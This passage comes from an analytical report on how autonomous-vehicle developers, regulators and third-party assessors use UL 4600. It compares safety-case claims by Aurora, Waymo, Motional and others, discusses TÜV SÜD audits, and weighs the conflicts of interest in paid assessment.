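UL 4600 could still become useful to companies seeking UN approval, depending on what evidence the authorities accept. The forum's working party on automated vehicles has been preparing guidance on this question for manufacturers, authorities and inspection bodies. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists a draft that was due for further work before the working party's September 2026 session. Developers will have a stronger reason to pay for a UL 4600 assessment if authorities accept it as supporting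 evidence, but they may decide against producing another document if each authority prefers a different format.

### What national governments have said

Governments with quite different legal systems supported the UN drafts. The European Union, the United Kingdom, Canada, China and the United States all praised them at the March session. The Council of the EU included the new ADS regulation in a document on the EU's position for the June vote. Australia's representative had welcomed the drafts in January, noting that they took account of his country's unusual position as a party to the type-approval agreement that does not issue type approvals.

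OICA, the international association of carmakers, also praised the result but stressed the need for further harmonization. Its support contrasts with the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's opposition to compulsory process measures in 2021, perhaps because carmakers mind compulsory safety cases less when a single set of rules opens many markets.

A government's support for the UN rules is little evidence of its view of UL 4600. But that support seems to give a company planning to sell in several countries good reason to start from the UN requirements and use UL 4600, if at all, to help meet them.

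According to GlobalAutoRegs, China's representative told the UN working party in January 2026 that the country's national regulation followed the draft global technical regulation but added further and more detailed provisions to fit the Chinese regulatory system. Manufacturers in China will therefore have to meet requirements beyond the UN text, whether or not they also use UL 4600.

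## What developers say about UL 4600 and what outside assessors have checked

NHTSA, California and the UN forum do not require UL 4600, so companies use it by choice. Most of what outsiders know about this use comes from the companies' own safety reports. Waymo, Aurora and Motional have all drawn on UL 4600 but have publicly claimed only to align with it. TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, has audited parts of Waymo's and Aurora's safety work, but against documents other than UL 4600.

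### Uber ATG

Uber's self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group (Uber ATG), helped draft the standard. Its head of safety, Nat Beuse, was among the first members of the UL 4600 panel. In the press release for the first edition (Underwriters Laboratories, 2020), he called voluntary standards an important consideration for every company in the field and praised the pace of UL's process, but he did not promise that Uber would conform to UL 4600.

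Uber ATG published its own safety case framework under a Creative Commons licence in July 2019, more than eight months before UL 4600 came out. The unit's five safety principles were that a vehicle should be proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient and trustworthy. Kenner (2019), then the unit's director of product safety engineering, wrote in slides for the *Consensus Safety Measurement Methodologies for ADS-equipped Vehicles Workshop* that Uber was developing a safety case to demonstrate "conformance to these principles". The framework did not claim to conform to UL 4600.

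Anyone with a copy of the standard can go through such a framework clause by clause and look for matching claims. This comparison shows which subjects the company meant to argue about, but not whether the arguments succeed, because the framework contains claims and the evidence is in internal files. A claim that the vehicle detects pedestrians in glare would count as a match even if the test data were poor. The comparison can also understate what the company has covered, since a topic missing from the public framework may appear in a document the company kept private.

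Beuse thought UL 4600 was valuable because it made a company assemble its safety argument in a structured way. "You can't pick up UL 4600 and design a vehicle to it," he told Mobility Engineering Technology in 2020. He expected developers to read it alongside guidance from SAE, IEEE and ISO and work out what applied to their own vehicles. Developers have mostly taken a similar approach in later statements.

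### Aurora

Aurora, which now concentrates on self-driving trucks, took over Uber ATG in January 2021. Beuse also moved to Aurora, whose framework has the same five principles. In *Out on the Road* (2021), Aurora described this framework as "informed by" industry standards and best practices, including UL 4600, and said it did not expect any single standard to cover all aspects of self-driving safety.

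Beuse and Lieu (2023), in *Assurance Through Safety Cases*, credited UL 4600 as the first standard to address the whole of safety assurance for automated vehicles. But Aurora had to add to it because the company was testing its trucks with human operators on board, and UL 4600 deliberately excludes such testing. Aurora wrote its own claims about hiring, training and certifying the operators and monitoring them at the wheel. When it prepares a safety case for driverless trucks, it removes these claims and adds others, such as that the truck can bring itself to a safe state after a fault.

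This is fairly good evidence that Aurora's engineers worked with the text, since they had to know what it covered, but it does not show how many of the requirements Aurora meets. In its framework, Aurora claims that it reviews prevailing standards and documents its adherence to them, but the claim does not name any. Beuse and Lieu explained that this lets Aurora retire an outdated standard without rewriting the argument. The drawback is that Aurora could stop using UL 4600 and outsiders would see no change in its public framework.

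Beuse and Lieu also opposed making safety cases compulsory. They feared that companies would write them to satisfy an enforcer, and that an exercise meant to make engineers question their own work would turn into box-ticking. That risk is real but a weak reason for a company not to disclose which standards it meets, and Beuse and Lieu themselves wanted every developer to share its safety case openly. Aurora has since become more supportive of regulators using safety cases, at least when the alternative in California was a mileage threshold.

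Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) came out when the company was close to completing the safety case for its first driverless route, between Dallas and Houston. In the section on industry standards, Aurora lists UL 4600 among those "applicable to self-driving technology", next to ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and two SAE documents. Aurora does not declare conformance there, although that would have been the natural place to do so, and the wording is vaguer than in 2023.

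### Waymo

Waymo at first only cited UL 4600. In *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*, Webb, Smith and colleagues (2020) called it a "suggested standard", six months after its publication, and noted that it does not prescribe any overall design process or safety methodology. They reviewed it along with several other approaches, including mathematical models of safe following distance and an NHTSA research report on test scenarios, and found many of these worth considering but none fully sufficient.

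Waymo's *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023) quotes UL 4600's definition of a safety case and uses its definition of "acceptable". It takes other key terms from ISO standards, including "unreasonable risk" from ISO 26262 and "acceptance criterion" from ISO 21448. The stated aim was to harmonize the safety framework Waymo had used for years with outside best practice.

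Using two definitions is a weak statement of alignment with UL 4600, because it does not commit Waymo to any particular clause. The 2023 paper describes how Waymo builds its safety case but does not present the safety case itself, so readers could not use the paper to check conformance.

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) cites the third edition of UL 4600 among the publications that have shaped thinking on ADS safety. It sets out 12 criteria that Waymo uses to approve a new release, covering matters such as cybersecurity, predicted collisions and stranded vehicles, but omits the numerical targets.

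Favarò and colleagues also describe how Waymo guards against errors and bias in its safety case. Certified safety experts lead the team that writes it, and this team is separate from the people who develop and run the safety methods. Those people check that the team has described their methods correctly, and another internal reviewer looks for bias. UL 4600 would allow an in-house assessor of this kind, but they do not describe the review as an assessment against the standard, so it is not evidence of conformance.

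### Motional and other developers

Motional, a robotaxi company backed by Hyundai, is more direct. Its *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* (2026) reports "tailored application" of standards such as ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and UL 4600. Tailoring a standard means selecting and adapting its requirements to suit a project. UL 4600 allows some tailoring, but "tailored" could also mean that Motional skipped requirements it needed to meet, so this too is stated alignment.

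Motional's definition of a safety case closely follows the one in UL 4600 but replaces "safe" with "absent of unreasonable risk". A board of the company's leaders approves each safety case and decides whether to accept the remaining risk. When Motional published the assessment, it was carrying passengers in Las Vegas with a human supervising the vehicle, and it planned to start a driverless public service later in 2026.

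Other developers discuss safety cases without tying them to a particular standard, which by itself does not put a company on the scale. Waabi, a trucking developer, promised in *A Scalable Approach to Safety* (2023) to provide further evidence in later publications and in its safety case. Kodiak has been extending its driverless safety case to public roads. Gatik has published a framework for assessing its safety case, which Favarò and colleagues cite as a commitment to validation.

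### Suppliers and SAE

Edge Case Research (2020), the safety firm that helped write UL 4600, included a slide headed "Industry Support for UL 4600" in a presentation that October. It listed developers such as Argo AI, Aurora, Baidu and Uber ATG, the chipmakers Intel, Infineon and NXP, and three insurers. "Support" is vague here, and for several of these organizations it meant only that they had sat on the panel. Argo AI has since shut down, in 2022, and Uber ATG is now part of Aurora.

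Suppliers are hard to place on the scale because UL 4600 concerns the safety case for a whole vehicle. A chipmaker can provide evidence that its processor handles faults correctly, but the developer still has to show that the car is safe with that processor in it. UL Solutions therefore advises integrators to confirm their suppliers' safety arguments (*UL 4600 Edition 3 Updates Incorporate Autonomous Trucking*, 2023).

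The simulation company Ansys, a partner of Edge Case, helped draft the standard and then used it in marketing. In Ansys' *UL 4600* (2020), a company executive described the standard as a step-by-step path for proving safety claims and presented Ansys software as a complete set of tools for applying it. Beuse was less optimistic, holding that nobody can design a vehicle to UL 4600. Buying the tools does not ensure conformance, since the standard also covers tool qualification, which requires developers to justify their trust in the software they use.

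UL 4600 could also affect companies through other standards. On 2 June 2020, Underwriters Laboratories (2020) announced a memorandum of understanding with SAE International, the engineering association that defines the levels of driving automation. The two bodies agreed to avoid duplicating work, help stakeholders take part in each other's projects and look for standards to develop together. SAE's director of ground vehicle standards said they would "apply aspects of UL 4600" in the standards of SAE's On-Road Automated Driving committee.

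If the committee did so, some companies may follow parts of UL 4600 without mentioning it. Motional, for example, aligns its practices with that committee's guidance. But the memorandum was a statement of intent, and a company that meets an SAE standard containing a few ideas from UL 4600 would still fall far short of conforming to it.

Engineers are also combining UL 4600 with ISO 5083, its newer international counterpart. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083*, published by SAE in April 2026, treats the two as complementary frameworks for the safety of an automated driving system.

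### What outside assessors have checked

TÜV SÜD's audits of Aurora and Waymo are the most substantial outside checks that these developers have announced. Waymo (2025) described two audits, one of its safety case programme and one of its remote assistance, in which staff give a vehicle extra information when it meets an unusual situation. The criteria came mainly from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group within SAE.

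| Audit | What TÜV SÜD examined | Yardstick |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora, begun June 2024 | The safety management system, through documents and through interviews with the chief executive, safety leaders and randomly chosen employees | AVSC report on safety management systems |
| Waymo, announced November 2025 | How the company manages and assesses its safety case, through policy documents and staff interviews | AVSC best practice on safety case assessment; ISO 15026-2 |
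| Waymo, announced November 2025 | Training and working practices in remote assistance, including a site visit of several days | AVSC best practice on remote assistance |

The audit of Waymo's safety case programme comes closest to a UL 4600 assessment. TÜV SÜD reviewed the whole process, from writing claims and finding evidence to putting the policies into practice. An auditor can confirm that Waymo has a sound routine for collecting evidence about pedestrians in glare without deciding whether that evidence is strong enough. This limit partly applies to UL 4600 too, because its independent assessor mainly checks that the safety case is complete and traceable.

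They differ more in what the company has to cover. ISO 15026-2 sets minimum requirements for the structure and contents of an assurance case, the general term for a structured argument about a system, and it applies well beyond vehicles. It has no equivalent of UL 4600's long lists of things that can go wrong with a driverless car. A company could therefore satisfy ISO 15026-2 with a well-organized argument that overlooked a hazard on UL 4600's lists, though it might catch the hazard through the AVSC guidance or its own analysis.

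Waymo called the AVSC document and ISO 15026-2 the leading industry standards for assessing and managing safety cases. It evidently considers them a sufficient basis for an audit, which is a modest setback for UL 4600 because Waymo is prominent. The AVSC, in which Aurora, Motional and Torc take part, is also closer to the industry than the panel that approved UL 4600. That panel included a consumer group and an insurer as well as developers.

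Aurora commissioned a two-month audit. Aurora says the auditors found that the company went beyond industry guidance and that its safety management system was effective. A good safety management system makes it more likely that someone will notice and fix a weak safety case, but it cannot replace an assessment of the safety case itself.

Kodiak chose a different kind of check, a driving score from Nauto, which sells AI tools for fleet safety. The score lets people compare Kodiak's system with trucking fleets. It is easier for customers to understand than a safety case, but it measures past driving, and a truck can drive smoothly for months before it meets a rare situation that its software handles badly.

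The trucking company Torc plans a deeper review. It has engaged a third party to evaluate the framework of its safety case, the arguments and the quality of the evidence for each claim, and it will not deploy driverless trucks without that party's endorsement. This review could reach the fourth level of the scale, conformance confirmed by a third party, but only if the assessor evaluated the safety case against UL 4600 and reported that it conformed. Torc does not name a standard in its description of the review.

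### What assessors sell

In its 2023 article on the third edition of the standard, UL Solutions said that it provided "training and assessments for UL 4600" and called a trusted, independent third party crucial for safety. The company's current services page, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety Training and Advisory*, lists help with interpreting the standard and developing safety cases, but not UL 4600 certification.

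Certification goes further than an assessment because it results in a certificate issued under a defined scheme. In June 2023, UL Solutions (2023) announced that a US accreditation board had approved it as a certification body for functional safety and autonomy safety. The announcement lists schemes for five standards, among them ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. It does not list UL 4600, but the list is introduced by "including" and may be incomplete. The omission would be consistent with UL 4600's own procedure, which does not produce a certificate.

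Edge Case Research sells help with building safety cases. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) describes a template for building safety cases that comply with UL 4600. The template's main claim is that the automated driver is safe enough for the conditions in which it will operate. Three arguments support this claim: the organization is trustworthy, its engineers designed and tested the system rigorously, and it deals properly with hazards that appear in operation. The firm has published the first nine levels of the template, saying that safety should not be a competitive advantage.

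No developer has enough driverless miles before launch to show a low rate of serious crashes, and the template also addresses this problem. Wagner and Carlan propose that the developer rely on a combination of testing, sound engineering, safety culture and feedback from the road, and keep checking its assumptions once the vehicles are in service. They want the safety case to be "live", with links to current test results and performance indicators, so that a software change flags the claims it affects. This would make a UL 4600 safety case easier to maintain, but a developer using the template still has to supply the evidence and have someone assess it.

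Edge Case helped write UL 4600, advises developers on applying it, and sells safety software, so it has several interests in the standard. Torc lists Edge Case among the third parties it works with as it seeks neutral evaluations. Torc is also the first publicly announced commercial partner for Guardian, Edge Case's risk-tracking software. Torc has not said that Edge Case is the party whose endorsement it needs. If so, Edge Case would be judging a customer whose business it presumably wants to keep.

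Defenders of paid assessment usually argue that nobody else could do the work. A single safety case may rest on hundreds or thousands of pieces of evidence, as Beuse and Lieu point out, and few people have the expertise to judge them. Regulators could pay for the reviews instead, but Koopman thought in 2021 that NHTSA had far too few staff who understood software. An in-house assessor depends on the developer even more than an outside firm with many clients does.

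This defence is convincing about payment, but it does not justify letting the same firm help write a safety case and then assess it. AV STEP would have barred assessors with a financial stake in the applicant. Torc's assessor gives feedback during the work to help make the safety case satisfactory. This probably improves the safety case, but an assessor that has guided the work for months may find it awkward to reject the result.
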